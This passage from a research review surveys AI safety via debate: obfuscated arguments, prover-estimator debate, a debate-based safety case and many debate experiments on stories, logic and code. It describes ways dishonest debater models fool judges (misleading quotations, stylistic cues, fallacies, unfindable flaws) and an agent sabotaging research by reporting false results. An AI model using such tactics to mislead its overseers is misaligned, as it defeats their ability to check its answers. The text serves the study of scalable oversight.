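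Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said that the protocol does not solve the 2020 examples and that the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, was a bit misleading.

Barnes had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. Judges could already ignore every long, fragile argument to avoid being fooled, but they would then ignore the correct ones too.

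The new rules have much the same effect. Suppose an honest prover explains a floating iceberg in 30 steps, all of them necessary, under rewards set for ρ = 4. The estimator claims that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, but that it doesn't know which. It therefore gives each step a 29/30 probability of being correct, or about 97%. The prover picks a step, the judge confirms it, and the prover earns 1/30. If the estimator had told the truth, the prover would have earned 1/16, so the estimator does better by rejecting a true claim. The disagreements at the leaves of the 2020 physics trees were about as small.

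Setting the rewards for ρ = 30 would remove the estimator's incentive to lie, but it would also lower the payoff for honesty from 1/16 to 1/900. With three levels, the payoff would be less than 1/800,000.

Brown-Cohen and Irving did not dispute this, and Irving replied to Barnes, "I agree with this!" Their post says that stability "is required for usefulness, but not for safety", and that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. If the prover can't find stable arguments, its average payoff falls, so developers can tell that training has not worked and would be left without an answer rather than with a false one.

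Pfau thought this was bigger news than Barnes did. Pfau suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that these arguments need only threaten completeness, and that those people should change their minds significantly. Pfau also asked whether Barnes's real concern was that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Barnes answered that the main point was the unsolved examples.

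The disagreement is partly about what debate is for. A protocol that rejects doubtful arguments is very useful to a developer who mostly fears being deceived, but it does very little for one who needs answers to questions whose only known arguments are long and fragile. No one knows how many questions are like that.

According to Barnes, a more complete solution would separate arguments in which the debaters would quickly notice any flaw from arguments in which they would not. In the RSA-2048 example, debaters could quickly spot a bad step in the proof behind the primality test, but could not quickly find the range that contains a factor. A protocol that made this distinction could accept some arguments that are large and fragile when written out for people. It still would not reach knowledge for which a model has no argument that people can understand. Prover-estimator debate does not distinguish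 the two kinds of argument, because its rewards depend on how sensitive an argument is to errors, regardless of whether the debaters would have spotted one.

### A safety case that depends on the protocol

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person roughly one to three working weeks. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. They argue that debate training would make the agent answer correctly almost all the time, and that the setting could tolerate the few remaining errors.

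To explain why winning debates should mean being right, Buhl and colleagues imagine someone expanding the entire argument tree and asking a judge about every path. This would take far too much work, but they hypothesize that it would give correct answers. Debate is supposed to give the same answers with much less work. This fails if obfuscated arguments win, because the full expansion would expose the flaw and the debate would not. They therefore rely on prover-estimator debate, which its designers had not yet published.

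Every claim in the sketch is supposed to rest on evidence, but Buhl and colleagues left the evidence box blank for the claim that the arguments are stable. They say that the protocol returns no answer when an argument is unstable, which keeps it safe but makes it less useful. This could be a serious drawback in AI research, where, they note, good judgement about what to try next may be hard to defend step by step.

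Buhl and colleagues also point out that the protocol does not penalize a prover for defining a term differently in different subclaims, which cross-examination prevented in the iceberg debates. The prover's blind answers at the bottom of the tree keep the underlying facts consistent, but the researchers still see a danger that an argument will look valid only because a word has changed meaning. They hope a later protocol can combine the two methods. The new rules may therefore have weakened the fix for ambiguity in order to deal with obfuscation.

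Training also might not find the equilibrium the theorem describes. Buhl and colleagues say turning a model's intuitive knowledge into explicit arguments might take very large trees. They do not claim that their safety case is strong with current techniques.

### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator began as copies of the same small Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 billion and 8 billion in two others. Larger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, took the place of the judge.

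Each round of training began with three debates on every question in a batch. The researchers then trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's answers. They updated the prover only every fifth round, because the theory calls for an estimator that has already adapted to the prover's current strategy.

Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend. The 1-billion-parameter prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. The larger models showed no steady improvement either, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator's probabilities stayed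 close to 50% throughout, although it had access to the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice, because the usual training methods may never reach the equilibrium. Their results are compatible with this, but a simpler explanation is that these models could not play the game. If a prover cannot break a claim into relevant subclaims, the estimator has little to learn from. Guan and Hou describe the failures as structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. Results from a prover that hardly changes during training can't show how a prover that did learn would end up behaving.

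The theorem's guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which the experiment did not meet. The subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, so the arguments were not stable. The estimator was far from a best reply to the prover, and the judge's answers were noisy. Guan and Hou themselves say that their results do not refute the protocol.

The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow to save computing power, did not plant hidden flaws in the arguments, and did not measure whether the prover was hiding any. Their training failed before the prover showed any sign of learning a strategy, honest or dishonest.

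## What language-model debates about hidden texts have shown

Four studies from 2023 and 2024 drew their questions from QuALITY, as Guan and Hou did, but used simpler rules. In each, debates helped judges who could not read the text. None of the researchers traced a wrong verdict to an obfuscated argument. This is only weak evidence that such arguments are rare, because a short debate about a short story has almost no room for one.

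### Questions about a story the judge cannot read

The researchers needed questions that are easy to answer after a careful reading but close to guesswork without one. QuALITY suits this because it tested every question on two groups of readers. In the harder part of the dataset, most people who had 45 seconds with the text chose the wrong answer, while people with unlimited time chose the right one. Each question has four possible answers, and for debates the researchers kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

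Most of the texts were old science-fiction stories, so judges could not rely on general knowledge. In 91% of the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges started out between 45% and 55% confident. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, or about 5,000 words.

Debaters also needed a way to prove what a story contained, so they marked passages as quotations, and a program checked each one against the text. The judge could then trust that a verified quotation was in the story, though not that it meant what the debater claimed.

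One debate between people, about the story "The Cool War", shows how such disputes were settled. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to two Cuban agents. The honest debater said Pashkov wanted to use the agents as scapegoats. The dishonest debater said he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him favouring "any disturbance close to the United States". After the first round, the judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer.

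The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge had also asked the dishonest debater for more of the conversation about the sale, and the extra lines showed Pashkov pocketing the invoice. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. Another judge, who heard only a consultant defending the wrong answer, did not get the question right.

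The dishonest debater's first quotation was genuine but misleading. The honest debater could expose it because the evidence against it appeared a few pages later.

### How the four studies ran their debates

Michael and colleagues at New York University used human debaters because they wanted the best available in 2023. Twelve of their 19 participants came from the university's debate team. Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, with up to 250 characters of quotation. Debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time and then took turns. After each round, the judge asked questions, gave a probability for each answer, and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue. The average debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story.

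Human judges were right more often after these debates than after questioning a lone human consultant. The team estimated that judges would have reached only about 92.5% accuracy even with ideal debates, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct.

When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new material per round as human debaters did, and often repeated itself. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Because GPT-4 was so weak at defending wrong answers, the test was unlikely to reveal a sophisticated way of cheating.

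*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes how researchers at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 to win debates. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each debater gave a single speech without seeing the other's. At the same time, the researchers trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, by showing it the correct answers to the training questions.

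On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A judge that saw only the questions and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, so some wrong answers must have looked wrong even without the story. Debates therefore added about 6 percentage points before training and 11 after. Radhakrishnan found no strong link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

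Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy. Without training the debaters, the researchers had the model write several versions of each speech and a second model choose the one most likely to persuade the judge. The main comparisons used 16 versions, though the researchers also tried 32. Debates had three rounds, with both sides writing at the same time and limited to 150 words per speech. In a tournament of 20 debaters of varying strength, the more persuasive ones were especially persuasive when defending correct answers. When equally matched copies debated each other, judges were more accurate with the more persuasive models. With consultants, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate.

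If choosing the most persuasive speeches had also selected for obfuscated arguments, accuracy should have fallen as debaters improved. But picking the best of 16 or 32 short speeches is a limited search, and a model would probably need many rounds of training to discover an elaborate dishonest strategy.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did some of that training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates, then had the models debate themselves. At each of its two turns, the model being trained wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The model learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side at the end of the debate.

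After this training, the final model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates. The training also raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although neither the debaters' rewards nor the judge's training in this experiment depended on whether the verdicts in those debates were correct.

| Study | Debaters | Judge | Size of test | Accuracy after debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
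| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 154 debates | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 87 debates | 78% | 80% with a consultant |
| Radhakrishnan | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | 500 questions | 77.7% | 67.0% with no debate |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 47 questions | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with no debate |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 47 questions | 76% | 54% with a consultant, 48% with no debate |
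| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4-Turbo | 433 questions | 77% | 68% to 75% with consultants |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the questions, judges and time limits differed. Some of the comparisons also overstate debate's advantage. Arnesen and colleagues point out that Khan's GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, whichever answer they defended. A judge that nearly always agrees with a consultant will be right only about half the time, so part of debate's lead came from the judge's tendency to agree with consultants.

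### Why judges chose the wrong answer

Accuracy alone cannot show whether obfuscation caused any mistakes. Two of the teams also read the debates in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer and labelled each debate with one or more causes of the mistake.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Human debaters (about 24 wrong verdicts) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (about 57 wrong verdicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater made poor use of the evidence | 46% | 67% |
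| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21% | 26% |
| Quotations could not easily show the right answer | Not listed | 26% |
| The story only implied the right answer | 4% | 14% |
| Even an attentive judge would struggle to follow the debate | 4% | 9% |

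The largest cause in both studies was that the honest debater failed to use evidence from the story. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often left out a quotation that clearly supported the right answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Other honest debaters wasted space by repeating quotations. A better debater would have found the flaw in these cases.

Some of the debates in which the honest side failed to answer properly could still have involved an obfuscated argument, because a debater who knows that an argument is wrong but cannot locate the mistake will also answer poorly. Neither list of causes distinguishes this from overlooking a good reply. After each of their debates, Michael and colleagues had the debaters fill in a form about why they had won or lost and how well each side had responded, but it had no question about whether they had known an argument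 was wrong without being able to say where.

Going by the percentages, about one debate between people and five between models were confusing. These debates might contain flaws that can't be found, but poor writing or a badly explained plot could also have made them confusing.

In some cases, quotations could not easily show the right answer. An honest debater may understand a character's motive from the whole story but have no short passage that proves it. This makes the true answer harder to defend, even against a simple argument. Barnes and Christiano had a similar worry about experts who know more than they can demonstrate to a layperson.

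When Khan and colleagues combined up to six human verdicts on each question and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The combined verdict was wrong on only one to three of the 47 questions. If obfuscated arguments had regularly beaten the honest side, adding judges should not have helped much, since the honest debater would still have had no flaw to point to. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from correcting careless judges and how much from averaging over stronger and weaker debates.

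Judges also differed a lot in accuracy. In the New York University study, the two best judges decided 36 human debates in total and were right in all of them. This suggests that attention and skill mattered, although the researchers picked out these two after seeing the results.

### What the researchers said about obfuscation

Michael and colleagues wrote, "We don't observe obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in our setting," but added that their setting was very different from OpenAI's. Their debaters could quote evidence and answer the judge's questions, while OpenAI's team had used recursion and picked tricky questions to find the limits of debate. Michael and colleagues recommended watching for the problem in debates on harder questions.

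The same paper uses a related word in a different sense. It attributes 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancy to experts "obfuscating the relevant evidence", meaning that the consultant knows which passage would reveal the error and avoids quoting it. Debate helps with this because a second expert who has read the story can immediately point to the passage, whereas even a second expert cannot pinpoint the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

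In a comment on the Anthropic update, a reader asked whether training had led the models to communicate in ways that people could not understand. Radhakrishnan replied, "We didn't see any of that, thankfully," but warned that it might appear with more training. The amount of quotation also stayed roughly constant, so the debaters were not winning by quoting more text. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates, which suggested that the models were getting better at finding evidence for their side.

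Khan and colleagues included no category for flaws that neither side could find. They came closest to describing a problem with long arguments in an experiment with up to six rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo became a noticeably worse judge after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. The researchers suggested two causes, both involving mistakes that can be found: weaker models could not keep track of a longer debate, and honest debaters kept choosing poor quotations.

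Arnesen and colleagues wrote that stronger models might find "strategies that perplex the judge and draw out debates", and gave obfuscated arguments as their example. Their own models had little opportunity to prolong a debate because each side had only two speeches.

### Judges who did not need the rebuttals

An obfuscated argument won under OpenAI's rules because the honest debater could not refute it. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to test how much refutation contributed to their results.

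With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time. When the researchers ran a separate consultancy for each answer and averaged the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose to 72%. When they showed the judge both consultants' speeches together, it rose to 75%. Full debate reached 77%, and differed from the previous setup only in that the debaters had trained against an opponent and could read each other's speeches.

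Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing the evidence for both answers. One-turn debates, which allowed no replies, were also as useful to the judge as two-turn debates. In a sample debate about why a family was travelling through space, each side accused the other of misreading a quotation and then returned to its own evidence. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that either the models' rebuttals were poor or the judge paid little attention to them.

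This limits what the experiment can show about obfuscation. If rebuttals hardly affect the verdict, a debater gains little by making an argument that the opponent cannot rebut. The same training could produce quite different behaviour if the rules rewarded a debater whenever the opponent failed to name a flaw.

### Mistakes that rhetoric can cause

Some dishonest tactics work even when the opponent could easily explain the flaw. In early training runs at Anthropic, debaters defending wrong answers learned to open by saying that the correct answer might seem right at first glance, but that a closer look favoured their own. Radhakrishnan described this as a simple stylistic cue that the judge liked. The tactic stopped being a problem once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debaters.

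Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo preferred longer speeches, including some that were less persuasive or of lower quality. It also sometimes changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. To address these problems, they limited speech length and judged every debate in both orders.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error in people. Each of the 369 participants read one debate between language models about who was guilty in a detective story, without having read the story itself. In most of the 68 debates, the researchers had altered one side's speeches by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by changing where earlier information reappeared so that it would anchor the judge's thinking. These changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6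 percentage points, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2.

The effect was similar in size for all four tactics, but the experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic. The results may also overstate what a debater could gain in a real exchange. Liu and colleagues kept the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to a new fallacy or complain about jargon. They also used only altered debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way.

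A fallacy is very different from an obfuscated argument because a competent opponent can identify the fallacy, though the judge may not listen. Better judges or clearer explanations might therefore solve the problem of fallacies, but they would not help an honest debater who does not know which step of an obfuscated argument is false.

### Which debate rules the studies used

None of the four teams used recursion or cross-examination. Their judges read the whole debate and decided which side had made the better case.

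| Study | Recursion | Cross-examination | Judge could ask questions | Speeches per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | No | No | Yes | 2.7 on average |
| Radhakrishnan | No | No | No | 1 |
| Khan and colleagues | No | No | In one version | 3 |
| Arnesen and colleagues | No | No | No | 2 |

The lack of recursion matters most, because recursion lets a debater rely on an enormous argument while the judge reads only one path through it. In these four studies, the judge saw only the speeches, so a debater could not rely on an argument that nobody had written down.

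Cross-examination would probably have changed little, because the ambiguity it prevents was rarely a problem. Words in the stories were usually familiar, and a quotation could supply the context. Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of their wrong verdicts, about two debates, to questions that depended on slight differences in meaning.

Letting judges ask questions had mixed results. In the New York University team's pilot debates, where judges could not ask questions, debaters repeated old arguments and sometimes left a judge's basic confusion unresolved, so the team let judges intervene. Khan and colleagues later found that human judges were equally accurate with and without questions. Model judges did slightly worse when a model asked the questions.

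A judge who can decline to decide has some protection against obfuscation, though some questions then go unanswered. Michael and colleagues let their judges stop with low confidence for this reason. Anthropic's plan for its debate research also allowed undecided debates, to reduce the obfuscated arguments problem. But the researchers left this option out of the experiment to keep it simple, so Radhakrishnan's results cannot show whether it helps.

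### Why a story leaves little room for an unfindable flaw

The most obvious limit of these debates is their length. In Khan and colleagues' debates, each side had at most 450 words. Writing out the logic example with one false leaf in 1,024 would take about 10,000 words at ten words per leaf, twice the length of a typical QuALITY story. Within the 450-word limit, even the 30 claims in one of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics trees, which was less than half finished, would get only 15 words each.

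But a short argument can contain a flaw that the opposing debater cannot find. Barnes's Bernoulli argument about the two water pipes needed only a few steps. It was difficult because Barnes could not check the doubtful step by looking something up. In a QuALITY debate, both debaters have the complete story, which is perhaps 400 sentences long, so an honest debater who doubts a claim about the plot can search all of it.

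This also makes the 2020 recipe for obfuscated arguments hard to follow, because a debater who can reread a story will find few subclaims about it that remain about 50% likely. The debater can check most claims about who did what, and in which order, against the text. Motives and relationships are less certain, but the researchers chose questions on which careful readers had agreed. Khan and colleagues also used only questions whose answers those readers had rated unambiguous.

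Verified quotations then let the honest debater show the judge what the search found. Khan and colleagues measured their importance by having GPT-4-Turbo debate with quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so letting the debaters explain the evidence helped the dishonest side. The researchers kept the explanations because people find them easier to read and real uses of language models would include them.

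The researchers wrote that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater "could simply create an alternative narrative" and the judge would have no way to find out. They expected other subjects to need an equivalent of quotations, such as experimental data in physics. They also noted that models may know things that no source states and no tool can easily confirm.

Michael and colleagues excluded questions that readers had said they could answer from one or two sentences, and debaters often had to combine several passages to support an answer. But these arguments were still small, and the team warned that debate might behave differently when experts draw on a large body of scientific knowledge or on patterns learned from many examples.

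Hiding the text also handicaps the judge in an unusually simple way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that hiding information does not affect the judge's ability to reason. Once a debater quotes the passage about Pashkov's invoice, the judge understands it as well as the debater does. By contrast, the lay judges in OpenAI's physics debates could read every word and still not know whether a step about displacement was valid.

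### What stronger models might change

The models in these experiments are much weaker than those available in late 2026. GPT-4 and Claude 2 date from 2023, Khan's team ran its human tests with GPT-4-Turbo that winter, and Llama 3 came out in 2024. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, Julian Michael said that the models of the time were not very good at debating or judging, and that improving them might take as much human feedback as companies already put into RLHF.

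Researchers have continued to use this design. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes QuALITY among its debate tasks, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) again has debaters who read the story and a judge who sees only the transcript. Carro and colleagues used a much newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5, in their 2026 experiments but did not give it a hidden text.

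If the four studies were repeated with current models, the most common mistake would probably occur less often, because a stronger honest debater should be better at finding the decisive quotation. The dishonest debater would also improve, and might become much better at choosing misleading passages or exploiting a judge's habits. But the honest debater could still search the whole story for the evidence against its claims.

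More training could matter in a different way, because a model learns whatever wins under the rules it trains on. As Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, the debaters nearly doubled the number of words they quoted in their speeches. Quoting more was a good strategy when the judge could not see the story and a program confirmed every quotation. Quoting more gives no such advantage on a mathematics problem that the judge can read in full, and Kenton and colleagues found debate much less useful on tasks of that kind.

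## What language-model debates on mathematics, code and logic have shown

Debates about mathematics, code and logic usually involve an ability gap, like OpenAI's physics debates, and their arguments can more easily contain a flaw that nobody can find than arguments about a hidden story can. Judges in these experiments often reached the wrong verdict. When researchers investigated why, they mostly found that judges had mishandled a good objection or that critics had not noticed anything wrong. They did not report a debater who knew that an answer was wrong but could not say why, although one result in mathematics leaves that possibility open.

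### Three ways for an honest debater to lose

An honest debater may lose because they fail to find the flaw in the other side's argument, find it but explain it badly, or explain it clearly to a judge who ignores or misreads the explanation. Obfuscated arguments cause the first kind of loss, because the honest debater cannot find the flaw. Clearer writing or a more careful judge would prevent the other two.

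A debater's failure to find a flaw does not by itself show that the argument was obfuscated. The debater may have argued poorly and missed a mistake that a closer reading would reveal, or may have taken the wrong answer to be correct and so had no reason to look for a flaw.

### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest comparison in 2024, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, including one based on the QuALITY stories, the judge could not see the text that the debaters had. In five others, the judge and debaters saw the same written questions: school arithmetic, short logic puzzles, exam questions from many subjects, questions that invite common misconceptions, and very hard science questions. The ninth task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

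Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters. Each debate had three rounds, with speeches of up to 150 words. For each speech, the model wrote four drafts and picked the most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy in all three groups of tasks. Comparing debate with a judge who answers without help is a harder test, and its results differed between the two kinds of gap.

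| Judge | Debate against answering alone, text hidden from the judge | Debate against answering alone, same written material |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The middle two rows are the most informative about supervising a stronger system. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap on the shared material. For the two judges in between, debate helped a little or not at all. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no clear difference.

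Even in tasks that hid a text from the judge, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the text itself. When the judge and debaters had the same material, the debaters had no hidden evidence to pass on.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges' training was partly responsible, because developers train models to answer questions far more often than to judge arguments. Asking judges to reason step by step did not help and sometimes made them less accurate. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, so the judges gained little from seeing each side respond to the other.

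The researchers also let the expert choose which answer to defend. On the shared written material, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer 84% of the time. When it chose the wrong answer and argued alone, judges usually accepted it. They caught the mistake much more often when an opponent argued for the other answer, but they also rejected right answers somewhat more often.

Every debater was more persuasive when defending the right answer, especially on the shared written material. If debaters had regularly used obfuscated arguments, that advantage should have been smaller. But Kenton and colleagues measured persuasiveness from single opening speeches and used models that had not been trained to win debates. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made them less persuasive when defending wrong answers.

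### What went wrong in 24 debates

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Half came from PrOntoQA, the logic task, and half from TruthfulQA, the task about common misconceptions.

| Main cause of the wrong verdict | PrOntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Judge looked at only part of the question | 0 | 2 |
| Honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
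| Question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| Judge needed outside facts | 0 | 1 |

The judge was at fault in 14 of the 24 debates. In the logic debates, the losing side had often identified the flaw correctly and the judge had failed to use it, though Kenton and colleagues do not give a count. In the 2020 failure, by contrast, the honest debater could not find the flaw.

Flaws are easy to find in PrOntoQA because a debater only has to compare each step of the reasoning with a list of facts and rules. Each question provides this list, which includes statements such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether some conclusion follows. The right option is a correct chain of reasoning. The researchers made the wrong option by reversing statements in that chain, changing "is" to "is not" or vice versa.

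In the six ambiguous cases, the dishonest debater chose a reading of the question that suited the wrong answer. OpenAI's team had used a question-definer to prevent this. In the other three debates, the honest side argued poorly, and only these could contain an obfuscated argument. Kenton and colleagues describe the debating in the two from TruthfulQA as obviously weak, which suggests that a better argument was available.

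This is the most direct evidence from the study, but the judge in all 24 debates was the same model as the debaters. Debates with weaker judges would be closer to the physics experiments, but the researchers did not classify the mistakes in those debates.

### Programs and grid puzzles

Programs and puzzles offer harder questions whose answers a computer can check. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results for debate on both. In one format, two debaters each wrote a solution and the judge could accept both, one or neither. Across all formats, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in one.

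The worst results came from programming tasks on which both solutions failed the tests. With GPT-5-mini debating, the weaker GPT-5-nano judged correctly 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako thought that a judge that sees two confident sides answer each other's objections tends to conclude that one must be right. This weakness is serious, but it isn't evidence about obfuscation, because neither side was defending a correct solution.

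Some of the solutions that failed the tests were not wrong. Elasky and colleagues, in later work with Goyal, traced the problem to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions. One task asked for a series of values over a date range that included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten values. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge accepted them, but they failed the test because its listed answer was nine.

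For their May 2026 paper, Elasky and colleagues used stronger models and two other datasets: competitive programming problems with improved tests, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A proposer wrote an answer and defended it. A critic, another copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. The judge then decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer with no critic.

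The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and recognizing wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Share each solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61% and 29% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63% and 13% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 14.0 points |
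| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |

The gains are statistically clear in the first three pairings and indistinguishable from zero in the last two. In the successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones.

In one programming task, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. For three nodes, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program would try to build a tree for a total of 3. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge recalculated it, tried three nodes with a total of 3, and rejected the program.

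Debate helps less when the judge is more accurate alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, giving the judge simpler instructions cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. When a copy of the debater judged under the original instructions, the gain was 3.3 points. In both cases, the judge's accuracy without a critic rose, while its accuracy after a debate hardly changed.

The critic's opening message supplied nearly all of the benefit. In the three successful pairings, removing every later speech left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The judge therefore needed only one good objection, and the debates never had to work through a long argument to reach a disputed step.

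### Judges who stopped checking

In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was about as good as the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could add little. The judges also made poor use of what it did add. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judge had done any checking of its own. With gpt-oss, it had done so in 67% to 82% of these verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judge had begun to summarize the two sides instead of testing their claims.

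In one gpt-oss debate, the critic pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The program printed 4 instead of 1. The critic misstated the output as 0, but its objection was sound and took one line to check. The judge drew up a table of test cases, wrongly wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

This is a clear case of a judge ignoring a flaw that the honest side had found. A judge can also be wrong when both sides are honest. In a debate from the larger Qwen pairing, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge rejected it after inventing a bug that a line in the program already prevented.

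How often judges behave like this is less certain, because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts and no person checked a sample of its labels. However, the drop for gpt-oss is probably too large to be a labelling error.

### A few fact-checks made judges worse

Judges who cannot check everything might still check a few claims. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three invented worlds. The debaters had a page-long description of the world. The judge did not, but could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the model that had read the description, a limited number of yes-or-no questions. The experiment used a larger and a smaller judge. The larger one had less information than the debaters, and the smaller one was also less capable.

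| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest side won, 70B judge | Dishonest side won, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Two fact-checks raised each judge's error rate by 7.5 percentage points. The figure for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, while each of the other figures comes from 318.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without fact-checks but incorrectly with some. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, the fact-checker had wrongly contradicted something the honest debater said. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text said that the government had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed", but it said no. In about 80% of the smaller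 judge's cases, the judge had checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a sign that the whole argument was sound.

In one mistake, bad evidence undermined a good argument, and in the other, the judge drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Neither involves a flaw that the honest debater could not find. The review covered only debates in which checking changed a right verdict to a wrong one, so it does not explain why the 8B judge chose the wrong side in nearly a fifth of debates without checks.

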